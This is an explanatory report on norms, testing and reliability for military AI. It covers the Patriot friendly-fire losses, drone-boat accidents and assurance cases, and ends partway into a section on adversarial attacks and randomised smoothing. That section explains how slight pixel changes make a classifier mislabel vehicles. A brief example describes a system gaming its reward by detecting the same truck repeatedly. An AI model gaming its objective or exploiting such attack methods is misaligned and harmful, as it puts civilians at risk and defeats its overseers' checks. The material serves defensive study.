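# Norms for Military AI, and How AI Safety Research Helps Defence Systems Work as Intended

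## What are norms for military AI, and what does it mean for a system to work as intended?

Military AI is artificial intelligence used by armed forces for any purpose, from steering drones to filling in travel forms. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, defines AI as systems that do tasks normally requiring human intelligence, such as perceiving, reasoning and deciding. A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct. Governments write some norms into law, policy or public pledges, while others exist only in practice. Norms for military AI determine which tasks a force may give to software, what it must check beforehand, and who is responsible for the outcome. AI safety research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended, and how to detect and limit the harm when they do not.

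Armed forces have used AI for decades. In the late 1980s the US military developed software that planned how to move people and supplies. AI became a strategic priority in 2017, when the US Department of Defense (which the current administration calls the Department of War) set up Project Maven to speed up its use of machine learning, and China published a national AI plan that included national security. The Belfer Center cites estimates that world military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023, and will reach $38.8 billion by 2028.

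### Four uses

Most public debate concerns weapons. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that Russia and Ukraine both fly AI-powered drones. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, warns that AI may take the lead in battlefield decisions as early as 2027. Jamming is one reason for the interest in AI. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (“Without GPS and a constant link”), by the Ukrainian news agency УНН, reports that onboard AI lets a drone or missile navigate, recognise targets and correct its course under jamming, but cannot yet replace the operator entirely. *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (“Found it, struck it. Now without an operator”), by Radio Svoboda's Мартищенко, describes AI as having the larger role.

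That disagreement affects what to call these drones. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This definition is close to the one in the US directive on autonomous weapons, which writers cite most often. However, *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) points out that no definition is universally accepted and that autonomy comes in degrees.

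Decision-support systems sort information or propose targets or plans, but a person makes the decision. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which US forces use, merges intelligence feeds for commanders and speeds up targeting. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, Harper (2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who said that the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, after the start of Operation Epic Fury in the Iran war. Another official credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about one every four minutes.

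Using language models for planning and analysis is newer. A language model produces text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. In August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, to its internal platform GenAI.mil. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, wrote that ChatGPT Mil was meant for unclassified, document-heavy work on planning, policy, logistics and administration.

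Much of what people do on the same platform is administrative. A person familiar with the work at OpenAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, that most military work is unclassified, and much of it is routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 and had 1.7 million users by the end of August. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports that it passed 2 million in a single week in September. Even routine uses can involve oversight. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, found officials pleased to be using AI to draft the documents that legislators rely on to supervise them.

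These uses overlap. A supply plan drafted in an office determines which unit has ammunition. Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, turns intelligence into options for commanders within seconds, so it serves as both a planning staff and a targeting tool. Sorting the uses helps mainly because it shows how much time a person has to catch a mistake, which ranges from an afternoon for the writer of a personnel memo to possibly none for the operator of a drone with a jammed link.

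### The forms a norm takes

Treaties legally bind states to one another, as the 1993 treaty on chemical weapons and the 1997 treaty on landmines do. No such treaty exists for military AI. Statutes bind people and organisations within one jurisdiction, but the best-known AI statute, the European Union's AI Act, explicitly excludes systems meant only for military use. Much of the detail is therefore in directives that ministries issue to their own staff. These directives are quick to issue and quick for a new government to drop. In 2025, US President Trump revoked an executive order on safe AI that President Biden had signed in 2023.

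A contract term binds only the buyer and the seller. A political pledge is a public statement by governments of how they mean to behave, and it has no legal force. One example is the eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons that a UN expert group adopted in 2019. A norm can also be an unwritten habit. For example, every officer in a targeting cell may watch the video before approving a strike because everyone there has always done so. A faster machine can gradually end this habit without anyone repealing a rule.

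Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, define the word more narrowly. In relations between states, they use it for expectations without legal force, which become "legal norms" only when they are codified. Their account of how norms spread comes from the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink. Advocates first propose a norm and choose how to frame it. Once enough important states accept it, others find it attractive to follow, and eventually the conduct becomes ordinary. Sweijs and Romansky stress that real cases do not follow this order so neatly, and that some states profess a norm for their reputation without changing what they do.

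### Inside and outside the armed forces

"Inside" means the armed forces and the ministry that commands them. They set norms by giving orders, training people, testing equipment and disciplining those who disobey. "Outside" means everyone else who can shape military conduct, including suppliers, courts, legislatures, and civilian agencies such as the US standards institute NIST, which publishes a framework for managing AI risk.

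Insiders see the classified test results and the operation itself, but they also have a mission to complete and careers that depend on it. Outsiders are more independent but have much less information. Their powers are also less precise. A legislature can withhold money and a court can declare an act unlawful, but neither is present when an officer approves a target.

Suppliers are a difficult case because they are outside the chain of command but know the model better than their customer does. Google, Meta and OpenAI at first banned military use of their models, then lifted the bans, which shows that a company's own policy guarantees little. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried to put limits in the contract. Vincent reports that it insisted on terms against the mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the freedom to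 use what it bought for any “lawful purposes”. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

### How a model learns, and what distribution shift is

In conventional software a programmer writes the rules, so an inspector can in principle read them. Most current AI comes about differently. Take an invented example, a reconnaissance drone whose camera model labels every vehicle it sees as military or civilian. Engineers collect, say, 100,000 photographs that people have already labelled. They show these to a neural network, which is a large formula with millions of adjustable numbers. Each time the network gives a wrong label, a training procedure nudges the numbers so that the error shrinks. In symbols, training looks for the settings θ that make the average error as small as possible:

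$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a photograph, $y_i$ its correct label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ the network's answer, $\ell$ the size of the error, and $n$ the number of photographs. Engineers write the procedure and choose the photographs, but nobody writes a definition of a military truck. The features the network uses to recognise one are encoded across its numbers, and they may not be features any engineer would have chosen. *AI and International Security*, a study by Puscas for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes an uncrewed ground vehicle that often encounters trees near warehouses and comes to rely on that association, although the two are unrelated. Language models learn from text by the same kind of adjustment, usually with further rounds of training on what counts as a good answer.

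The formula only ensures that the error is small on average over the photographs in the collection. The error may be larger under distribution shift, when the data a model receives in use differs from the data it was trained or tested on. Puscas describes a model trained on thousands of images of ships that still fails to recognise one when the weather changes. Some newer systems, including language models, handle unfamiliar material better, but Puscas notes that this ability brings its own safety problems and calls for more testing.

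A good test score can hide the problem. Suppose the engineers test the drone on 2,000 new photographs, 1,900 from summer and 100 from winter. It labels 1,843 of the summer pictures and 57 of the winter ones correctly, for an overall score of 95 percent. In January, over snow, the same drone is right only 57 percent of the time, not much better than tossing a coin, even though nothing in it has broken. Such shifts are more likely in war than in most settings, because the other side repaints its trucks, hides them under nets and moves them to places where nobody took training pictures.

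### Three ways to depart from what people intended

A requirement is a written statement of what a system must do and under which conditions. A system can fail to work as intended because the requirement does not capture what the commander wants, or because the system does not meet the requirement.

The requirement may be wrong. Suppose the staff want a drone to find vehicles that the enemy is fighting with, but the requirements document specifies a “military” label for every vehicle in army colours. The drone then labels an army ambulance as military, which meets the requirement but marks as a target something the laws of war protect. Testing the drone against the document will not reveal this mistake, because the document contains it. Machine learning adds another version of the problem, because part of the requirement is a numerical score that the system is trained to increase. Puscas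 imagines a system that is rewarded for each military truck it detects and learns to circle a small area, detecting the same truck again and again.

A system may also fail to meet a sound requirement. Say the staff rewrite the document: in summer, in daylight, over farmland, the drone must find at least 95 of every 100 enemy combat vehicles and wrongly flag at most 1 of every 100 civilian ones. The finished drone wrongly flags 4 of every 100 civilian vehicles. In the training pictures, army trucks usually stood under trees and civilian trucks in the open, so the network learned to treat shade as a sign of the army, and it flags farmers' vehicles parked in the shade. Puscas separates the "design specification", which engineers build in, from the "revealed specification", which is what the system turns out to do. Here the two differ, and a test under the stated conditions can expose the difference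 if it includes civilian vehicles under trees.

Finally, people may use the system in conditions the requirement does not cover. Suppose the engineers correct the fault with the trees and the drone passes its tests, but a brigade then flies it over a snowbound town in January. The requirement covered summer farmland, and the drone meets it there, so the departure from what was intended lies in the decision to fly the drone somewhere else.

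Planning tools run the same risk. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system produced plans in under a minute, 97 percent of them viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. The trial lasted two weeks, and the vendor had cleaned and reorganised the data before the software processed it. A headquarters that fed the tool raw message traffic during a battle would be using it under conditions the trial did not cover.

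The classification of a failure depends partly on the written requirement. If the drone's requirement had covered all seasons, its trouble with snow would count as a failure to meet the requirement. Reliability also depends on the requirement, because it is the probability that a system does what is required of it, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. A drone can therefore be highly reliable and still mark ambulances or be useless in snow. Different people also fix each kind of failure. Commanders and lawyers have to repair a bad requirement, engineers have to repair a system that doesn't meet a good one, and whoever assigns the mission has to keep the drone out of the snow.

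### Why a rule depends on known behaviour

The laws of war require forces to distinguish soldiers from civilians. An instructor can explain that rule to a recruit, who may then apply it in a place the instructor never mentioned. A drone has no such understanding, so whether a commander who relies on it to tell soldiers from civilians can follow the rule depends on its error rates in the place where it flies.

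A drone that meets the requirement can still produce many wrong alerts. If the corrected drone performs at the required rates over a district with 20 enemy combat vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones, it flags 19 enemy vehicles and 10 civilian ones, so about a third of its alerts are wrong. Over a town with the same 20 enemy vehicles and 5,000 civilian ones, it flags 19 enemy vehicles and 50 civilian ones. Nearly three quarters of its alerts are then wrong, although its performance on each vehicle has not changed. A commander who knows only that the drone "passed" cannot tell which of these situations applies. Even with these measurements, someone still has to set norms for how many wrong alerts are acceptable and what a person must do before acting on an alert.

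Outsiders also need to know how a system behaves to judge whether a state follows a norm. Sweijs and Romansky list verifiability, or whether anyone can confirm that a state complies, among the conditions that help a norm take hold. A force that has not measured how its own system behaves has little evidence of compliance to show an inspector, a court or an ally, even if it sincerely accepts the rule.

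There is little public evidence on whether military AI systems already in use reduce harm to civilians. The Belfer Center considers it plausible that AI will reduce misidentification and unintended civilian harm. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Project Maven's AI targeting had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A rise in deaths does not by itself show that the software was at fault, since forces may also have struck more targets or struck in more crowded places. Investigators would need error rates by place and type of target to separate these explanations, but the Pentagon's figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days only counts strikes.

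## How do defence systems fail, and can testing find the failure first?

The friendly-fire incidents involving the US Army's Patriot air-defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq are among the best-documented failures of an automated weapon. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, although the system's computer used criteria written by engineers, rather than a trained network, to distinguish missiles from aircraft. The case is therefore a useful baseline for judging newer systems.

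### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer classifies each one, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on a radar's emissions). In semi-automatic mode the battery fires only when an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an early-1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army psychologist, worked on early studies of Patriot that found its firing rules too "brittle" for lower altitudes, where tracks are often ambiguous. The Army initially told crews not to use automatic mode, but that changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to direct each step of the interception. Hawley, who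 argued unsuccessfully for caution in 1992, mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft during that war.

The first loss came on the night of 22 March 2003. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. As the pilot began to descend, the aircraft's flight profile matched the battery's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide, not on the known threat from Iraq. The battery then sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded query that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, but the Tornado did not answer. The RAF's board of inquiry concluded that the aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure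 that gave no warning in the cockpit. The crew therefore had no reason to follow the procedures for flying without IFF. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. (The British investigators call this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew was isolated, not that the machine was autonomous.) The crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have helped them recognise the aircraft as friendly. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had paid little attention to false alarms. They fired, and the missile killed both people aboard the Tornado. The investigators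 thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed.

Investigators disagreed about how many factors had contributed to the misidentification. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense' (2004)* reports that US Central Command attributed it to the failed IFF equipment and found that the crew had followed existing procedures. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training, and air routes that planners had drawn without allowing for the positions of the batteries. The longer list is more useful to a tester, because checking any single component would have missed most of these factors. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's encrypted IFF before take-off and found that it worked.

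After that loss, commanders wanted a second check before any battery fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference then produced a false radar track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired, and its missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Nathan White. The director either did not know the order would cause a launch or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to stop the missile in flight, which Hawley considers hindsight. The military took more than 20 months to release its report, according to *Investigation Finds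 U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004).

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war as a whole. Against ballistic missiles the system did well. Batteries engaged all nine that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. On the friendly aircraft, the Board's task force identified three shortfalls:

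- The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly.
- Air-defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's largely automatic way of operating, which would suit a heavy missile attack, was a poor match for a war with few enemy missiles and a great many friendly aircraft.

The task force recommended more control by operators, which helps only if operators do more than accept what the machine displays.

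Many training exercises had already shown the trouble with IFF, but the armed forces still went to war with it. The task force was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. No peacetime test, however, could have covered the standby arrangement that contributed to the loss of the F/A-18, because commanders improvised it during the war.

### Failures of newer systems

In June 2025 the US Navy was testing small uncrewed boats off California under Replicator, a Pentagon programme due to deliver thousands of drones by that August. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson, who said that a boat under tow had "received an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat towing it and capsized the support boat. The spokesperson did not say whether the command came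 from a person or a malfunction.

Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) quotes at length, gives a fuller account. An operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that disabled a safety lock meant to keep the boat out of autonomous mode until it was well out to sea. In that mode the software required the boat to keep 80 metres from every other object, but a line still tied it to the towboat. The boat sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side until the towboat overturned and threw its captain into the water. The boat then turned back towards the towboat at speed, for reasons that Manson says remain unclear. Another captain steered a vessel into its path, and another boat pulled the towboat's captain out of the water.

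The boat's first movements were consistent with its distance rule, which made sense in open water but not in a harbour at the end of a rope. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their current mode prominently. These changes left the distance rule as it was but made it harder to apply in the wrong place.

A second accident followed some weeks later. Reuters reported that one drone boat stalled during a test and, while officials worked on the software fault, another hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the moving boat approaching at high speed and hitting a wave just before the impact. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures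 combined with human error. The software failures included communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and the separate software that steered them. The Pentagon indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the suppliers of that software. L3Harris stood by its product and said the operator who sent the mistaken message did not work for the company. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment to Reuters, so much of the public account depends on anonymous sources.

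A YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet designed to fly alongside crewed fighters, crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026. The aircraft is one of the best-known AI projects in the US Air Force, but the accident had nothing to do with machine learning. The manufacturer's account, General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), attributes the crash to an “autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft”. The autopilot was a new design, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. It handles the basics of flight, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) describes it as separate from the "AI pilot" that gives it instructions. Flights resumed after about six weeks with corrected software. Nobody was hurt, and the failure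 came to light in testing, before the aircraft entered service.

This sample is small, and it is skewed because the public hears mainly about accidents that somebody filmed or leaked. In these cases, the faults arose from interactions between components or between a person and the machine: a dock operator and a software lock, a boat and another company's steering program, an autopilot and the weight of the aircraft it was flying. Testing a neural network by itself would not have exposed any of them.

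### Why most alarms can be false

Most of a system's alarms can be false even when every component works, as happened with the reconnaissance drone over the crowded town. Hostile tracks in air defence can be even rarer. Suppose an air-defence radar produces 100,000 tracks, of which 1 in 1,000 is hostile, and a classifier is right 99 percent of the time on both hostile and friendly tracks. It would correctly flag 99 of the 100 hostile tracks but also flag 999 friendly ones, so about 91 percent of its alarms would be false.

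| | Hostile | Friendly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| No alarm | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, or 9 percent. In general, if $p$ is the share of tracks that are hostile (the base rate), $s$ the chance of an alarm on a hostile track and $f$ the chance of an alarm on a friendly one, then

$$P(\text{hostile}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

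With $p = 0.001$, $s = 0.99$ and $f = 0.01$, about 9 percent of alarms are correct. If half of all tracks were hostile, 99 percent of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. An automatic mode that makes sense in a massed missile attack can therefore be dangerous when most aircraft are friendly, even if the software hasn't changed.

The real figures from 2003 were more lopsided than the invented ones. By the Defense Science Board's count, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a period when Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1. Patriot shot down friendly aircraft on two of those sorties, so it avoided hitting them on 99.995 percent. This overstates its reliability, since many of the aircraft may never have come near a battery. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. Both percentages are correct, so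 someone selling the system could cite the first and a critic could cite the second.

Engineers can improve the second figure by tightening the criteria for an alarm. In the invented example, they would have to cut false alarms from 1 in 100 friendly tracks to about 1 in 1,000 before half of the alarms were real. Tighter criteria also tend to miss more genuine threats. The British board wanted criteria that fitted Iraq's known missiles, but a battery using them might not have recognised a type that nobody knew Iraq had.

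The other way is to add a second check. If a second test is also right 99 percent of the time, and its errors are independent of the first test's, it passes 98 of the 99 real alarms and only about 10 of the 999 false ones. About 91 percent of the remaining alarms are then real. IFF was supposed to be such a check, but the equipment has to be running, and someone has to notice when it is not. The number of observations is also a problem. The task force estimated that Patriot units had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, and a one-in-a-million coincidence should occur about twice in two million observations.

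### What a run of successful trials proves

Suppose a system fails with some unknown probability $p$ each time it is used, and testers run $n$ independent trials without a failure. The chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. Testers usually ask for the highest failure rate that would still leave at least a 5 percent chance of it:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

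This value of $p$ is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A demonstration with 30 successes in a row is compatible with a system that fails almost one time in ten. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, testers need 2,995 trials with no failures. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 in total.

For very rare failures, the number of tests needed becomes impractical. In 2003, the risk of a friendly aircraft being shot down was 1 in 20,500 per sortie. Showing that the risk is below that level would take about 61,000 sorties without a shoot-down, one and a half times as many as the coalition flew in the war.

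The same arithmetic helps in reading manufacturers' statements. After reports of crashes in tests of the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril, a spokesperson called them “isolated examples” among hundreds of tests. DroneXL (2025) notes that the spokesperson cited more than 2,000 hours of tests and deployments but gave no success rate. Two thousand hours without any failure would support a claim of less than one failure per 670 hours or so. Because the Altius had failed, its record supports a weaker claim, but nobody can calculate how much weaker without the number of failures. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* quotes the company's reply that “we do fail … a lot” and that critics had picked a few incidents out of thousands of tests a year. That is a fair defence of a development programme, whose purpose is to break things early,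 but a buyer deciding whether to field the product needs the number of trials and failures for one fixed version.

All these calculations require trials that are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand successful flights in clear summer weather are little evidence of how the system will perform in winter. If the software always gives the same output for the same input, running one simulated scenario 3,000 times amounts to one trial. In war, an enemy who discovers a paint scheme that makes the classifier misidentify vehicles will put it on every vehicle, and the average failure rate from the test range will no longer apply. Defences against such deception are a separate field of research.

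Retraining can also make earlier test results out of date. When engineers retrain a network to stop it from mistaking shade for a sign of the army, they adjust numbers throughout the network, and its answers on quite different pictures may change. Strictly, the 2,995 trials were evidence about the old version. A small adjustment often leaves most behaviour unchanged, but engineers need new evidence to show that it has.

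*Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) describes a "lifecycle paradox": armed forces buy hardware over decades, while the AI models on it may need updates within days or hours. Suppose a test range can manage 100 trials a day. A full series of 2,995 takes a month, so if engineers update the model every week, the results always describe a version no longer in use. The owner of a system may not control when its model changes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many applications depend on models that outside companies maintain and can change without notice.

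### How a test programme works within these limits

No number of trials can cover every condition, so testers limit their claim to an operating envelope, the set of conditions in which the system has to work. For the reconnaissance drone, that might be summer daylight over farmland. Each added condition requires more trials. If the force also wants winter, night and towns, there are eight combinations of season, light and terrain, and showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in each one takes 23,960 trials in total, all without a failure. Commanders may reasonably prefer strong evidence for a narrow envelope to weak evidence for a wide one. They also need a way to keep the system inside the envelope. The Navy's test had a sensible envelope, which ruled out autonomy until the boats were out at sea, but a single mistaken message defeated the lock that enforced it.

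A computer can simulate thousands of missions overnight, including ones that would be too dangerous or expensive to stage. It is hard to see another way to test a whole air-defence battalion, because the test needs realistic numbers of targets and friendly aircraft. But a simulator contains only what its builders put in. It could have reproduced the loss of the F/A-18 only if they had thought to model false tracks from radar interference, launchers on standby, and an officer who gives a routine order without realising what it will do.

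Live trials are therefore partly a test of the simulator. Engineers can run the same 50 scenarios live and in simulation, then compare the results. If the real drone misses trucks that the simulated one finds, the thousands of virtual missions are much less useful as evidence until someone explains the difference. Who takes part also matters, because engineers know their system's quirks and avoid them without thinking. While the YFQ-42A was grounded, the Air Force had ordinary airmen, rather than engineers or test pilots, fly the competing Anduril YFQ-44A on a series of sorties, partly to work out the procedures for deploying it.

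An assurance case ties these pieces of evidence together. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Lee and colleagues, who call it a safety case, divide it into claims, evidence, and the arguments that link one to the other. For the drone, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe for finding combat vehicles over summer farmland in daylight, provided that an analyst reviews each alert. Beneath it would come narrower claims:

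- The drone wrongly flags at most 1 in 100 civilian vehicles in those conditions. The evidence is a set of test flights that included farm trucks parked under trees.
- Crews notice when conditions leave the envelope. The evidence is a field trial in which the weather changed.
- Analysts reject most of the wrong alerts. The evidence is an exercise with a realistic number of false ones.

The arguments are the reasons to believe that the test flights are representative of the district where the drone will fly, and that these three claims are enough to establish the top one. A critic can challenge any of these arguments. A case for the Patriot in 2003 would have had to claim that friendly aircraft reliably answer IFF queries, which the exercise records contradicted. Writing the case down would have required someone to sign a document that the available evidence refuted, though it would not have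 repaired the equipment.

The method comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and Lee and colleagues argue that several of its assumptions don't hold for AI. Engineers in those industries build to a precise specification, analyse the hazards beforehand, and can expect the same input to produce the same output. Developers of large AI models discover much of what a model can do only after training it. They often have no agreed right answer to test against, so they instead try to show that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. Lee and colleagues offer templates for such arguments and want the case updated as the system changes, with separate bodies to check it and keep it on record. They illustrate the approach with a government system for evaluating tenders. No enemy is trying to defeat that system, so it is still an open question how useful the approach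 would be for weapons.

Systems that change often might be certified incrementally, with each update triggering a review of only the parts of the case that it affects. Engineers can often identify those parts in conventional software, but this is much harder with a neural network, because one round of training may change its output for any input. Sofia and colleagues, who work at fortiss, a Munich research institute that offers itself as a partner for this kind of work, propose demonstrating incremental certification between 2027 and 2029 and validating the whole approach in realistic operations by 2030. They acknowledge that civilian industries have tried many of the methods, but that no one has yet shown whether they hold up under jamming and attack.

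Testing also has to continue after a system enters service, partly because use produces far more data than any test range. The simplest form is a routine check. After the loss of the Tornado, the commander-in-chief of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF challenge and response with a controller after take-off, to catch any fault that had developed since the ground check, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that any IFF failure would trigger a cockpit warning. For a learned classifier, the equivalent is to keep comparing its labels with what the objects turned out to be, and to record near misses as well as accidents, as a US Senate committee has proposed doing in a central repository. A force that does this can notice a rising error rate before anyone is killed. In combat, however, it is often hardest to establish what a target really was once it has been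 struck, so the records will be least complete for the cases that matter most.

### The Pentagon's test office and its budget

The Pentagon's Manual 5000.101 covers the testing of AI-enabled systems. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees tests of whether equipment works in realistic conditions. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would expand the office's duties, requiring it to ensure that autonomous weapons and military AI work “as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries” and are robust enough to minimise failures.

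The best argument for a smaller office is speed. Sofia and colleagues cite the war in Ukraine as evidence that quick software updates can influence battlefield outcomes within months, and a central review that takes a year would come too late to help. T.X. Hammes of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told Reuters that the Navy is used to taking years over a decision and now has to move fast. Manufacturers and the individual services also run many tests of their own. The Air Force defended its handling of the YFQ-42A by saying it prefers to accept risk during development and testing so as to avoid it in operations. Holding a weapon in review also puts troops at a disadvantage if they must fight with something worse in the meantime.

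Much of this, though, is an argument for faster testing, and a cut of two-thirds does not obviously make testing faster. The services and the manufacturers want their programmes to succeed, and Replicator's boats were in the water less than two months before a deadline for delivering thousands of drones. Anduril chose which figures for the Altius outsiders would see, whereas an independent office can insist on counting failures as well as hours. It can also test how people, radios and equipment from different suppliers work together, which no single supplier is responsible for. The problems with the Patriot batteries and the drone boats arose in how these parts worked together.

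Exercises had already exposed the weakness in Patriot's IFF, so more testing alone would not have saved the Tornado. Someone with the authority to delay the system or fund the repair also had to act on the results. Budget cuts still reduce what testing can show. If an office that could afford 2,995 trials of a system can now afford only a third as many, the lowest failure rate it can rule out rises from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, even if every trial succeeds.

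## What does safety research add for systems that see, steer and aim?

Testing covers only a sample of a system's behaviour, and an enemy looks for inputs that the sample missed. Safety research offers methods that cover more. Some prove that no input within a given range can change the output, and others catch errors while the system is in use. For drones, aircraft and sensors, the important methods make a classifier harder to fool, signal when its answer is unreliable, or back up an untrusted controller with a simple one that can take over. All of these methods depend on assumptions that an enemy can also attack.

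### Why a small change can flip a classifier

An adversarial input is one deliberately altered to make a model err. DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's agency for long-range research, cites an altered stop sign that any driver could still read but that a machine-learning system mistook for a 45 mph speed limit. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), DARPA official Matt Turek describes the two main forms of attack, which are adding noise to the sensor data and printing an "adversarial patch", a sticker that might make a classifier overlook a tank or label it a school bus.

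Noise can fool a classifier because tiny changes to many pixels can add up. A simple classifier might multiply the brightness of each pixel by a weight, add up the results, and label a vehicle military if the total is above zero. Suppose the picture has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who knows the weights brightens each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens all the others by 0.01, a change too faint for most people to notice. Each change raises the total by only 0.0001, but together the 10,000 changes raise it by 1. A civilian truck that scored −0.5 now scores +0.5, so the classifier labels it military.

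Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out and typically moves the total by about 0.01, a hundredth as much. That is why a classifier can pass thousands of tests with grainy pictures and still fail against a deliberate attack. For small changes, a real network often behaves much like a single weighted sum. An attacker with a copy of the network can work out which way to change each pixel with the calculation engineers use in training, applied to the picture instead of the network's adjustable numbers.

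### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is a defence that uses noise to obtain a guarantee. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them, and takes the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If $p_A$ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and $p_B$ the probability that it gets the runner-up, then no change to the original picture smaller than the certified radius $R$ can alter the result:

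$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. For σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.99 and $p_B$ = 0.01, Φ⁻¹ gives 2.33 and −2.33, so $R$ is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

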